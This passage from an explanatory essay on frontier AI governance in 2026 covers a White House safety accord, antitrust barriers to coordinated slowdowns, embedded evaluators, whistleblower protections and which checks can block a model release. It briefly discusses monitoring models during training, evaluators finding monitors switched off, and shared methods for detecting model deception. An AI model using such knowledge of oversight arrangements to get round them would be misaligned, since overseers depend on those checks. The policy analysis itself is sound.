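The proposal also leaves out what would make it binding. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first draft, but a limit that companies can raise whenever they judge their own safeguards sufficient would leave the decision with them, as it is now.

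### The White House accord

The leading American companies have already signed one joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. President Trump and six executives signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

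They agreed that companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor should then check the monitoring again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord will give directors better information if the companies follow it, and it covers training, which many rules don't. It doesn't require companies to get a committee's consent before a release. Meta's committee would also belong to a board that Zuckerberg can replace, so its independence would depend on him. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the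 president's anger, but not a fine.

### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. A company may slow down by itself, even because it has seen a rival slow down, but a mutual promise to release models later closely resembles a forbidden agreement. A safety motive might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work.

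Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on September 18, 2026, accusing them of such an agreement. They say most of the coordination took place on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The suit may fail because public praise for an essay is not a binding deal, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage such conversations.

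Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request by AI companies for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration suspects the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

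Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose ways to hold safety talks without an exemption.

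The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. They can share a method for detecting deception, for example, without reducing anyone's output. Agreeing on release dates does reduce output, yet that is the cooperation that would reduce what companies lose by delaying. A law such as Amodei's avoids this problem, because companies that obey a regulator's order to wait haven't made a deal with each other.

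### Evaluators and whistleblowers

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access like an employee's, but answers to an outside organization. Amodei wants these evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way staff train them. Someone with access to the company's records and staff might discover that monitors were switched off during an experiment three months earlier, which an ordinary tester who receives a finished model for a week can't see.

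Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, whereas AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation. They can warn that a release is dangerous, but someone else has to act on the warning. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has started a pilot that NPR found more restrictive than promised.

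METR has come closest to showing what such access can achieve. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a matter central to safety.

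Readers could not check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up, which may well be true, and publishing them could make the race worse. But a company can give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. A regulator or a board committee could read the full version without passing it to competitors.

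Governments do some testing of their own. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Officials can then find a danger before a model launches, but a test result doesn't give them the power to block the launch.

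Employees are often the first to know about a danger. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among SB 53's main provisions. The law bars developers from punishing employees who manage critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

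The law may not protect an engineer on a product team who happens to find a problem, because the engineer may not count as responsible for safety risks. The law also does not protect every disclosure of confidential information, so a company and a dismissed researcher can still disagree about whether a protected or an unprotected disclosure led to the dismissal.

### What can block a model now

| Check | Status in December 2026 | Power over a release |
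|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Signatories apply their own risk limits |
| White House accord | Signed, not legally binding | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary at Anthropic, pilot at OpenAI | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Proposal | Could block releases, training and internal use |
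| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal | Depends on who would enforce them |
| Suit by Public Citizen and others | Filed in November | Could block new models if the plaintiffs win |

No American official has a standing power to approve frontier models before release. Swenson reports that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November have stressed the need to regulate AI. But a new law would ordinarily need the president's signature, and the president rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September.

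### Entrenched leaders and hurried governments

Rules can protect the companies that help write them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $68 billion in revenue spends about 0.03% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends a fifth. California reduced this problem by giving lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. However, these lighter duties also apply to small companies with dangerous models, which have the least to lose in an accident.

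A limit on the speed of AI development can also keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a critic would expect the leading company to want exactly that. Karpf objects to letting that company set the pace, but he favors regulation because it changes what the market rewards. His objection is therefore strongest against a private agreement or an exemption written by the companies. A regulator could set the same limit after hearing from their competitors and the public.

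Governments have their own reasons to hurry. Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and an official who shares that aim may approve a model that an independent expert would hold back. Public agencies can also take unsafe risks without a profit motive, as NASA did when it launched Challenger. In a 2018 talk, published as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies were better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems and had the right incentives to try. The AI race since then has weakened the claim about incentives, but the doubt about governments remains. A public veto would work best with published criteria, expert staff, and a way for both the company and its critics to appeal.

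National rules may also leave foreign developers free to continue. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei says less about such an agreement in his second essay, though he welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

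Rules tied to a market apply to some foreign companies. A Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe has to follow the AI Act, just as an American one does. But if the developer publishes the weights, people anywhere can keep using copies even after the Commission orders it to withdraw the model.
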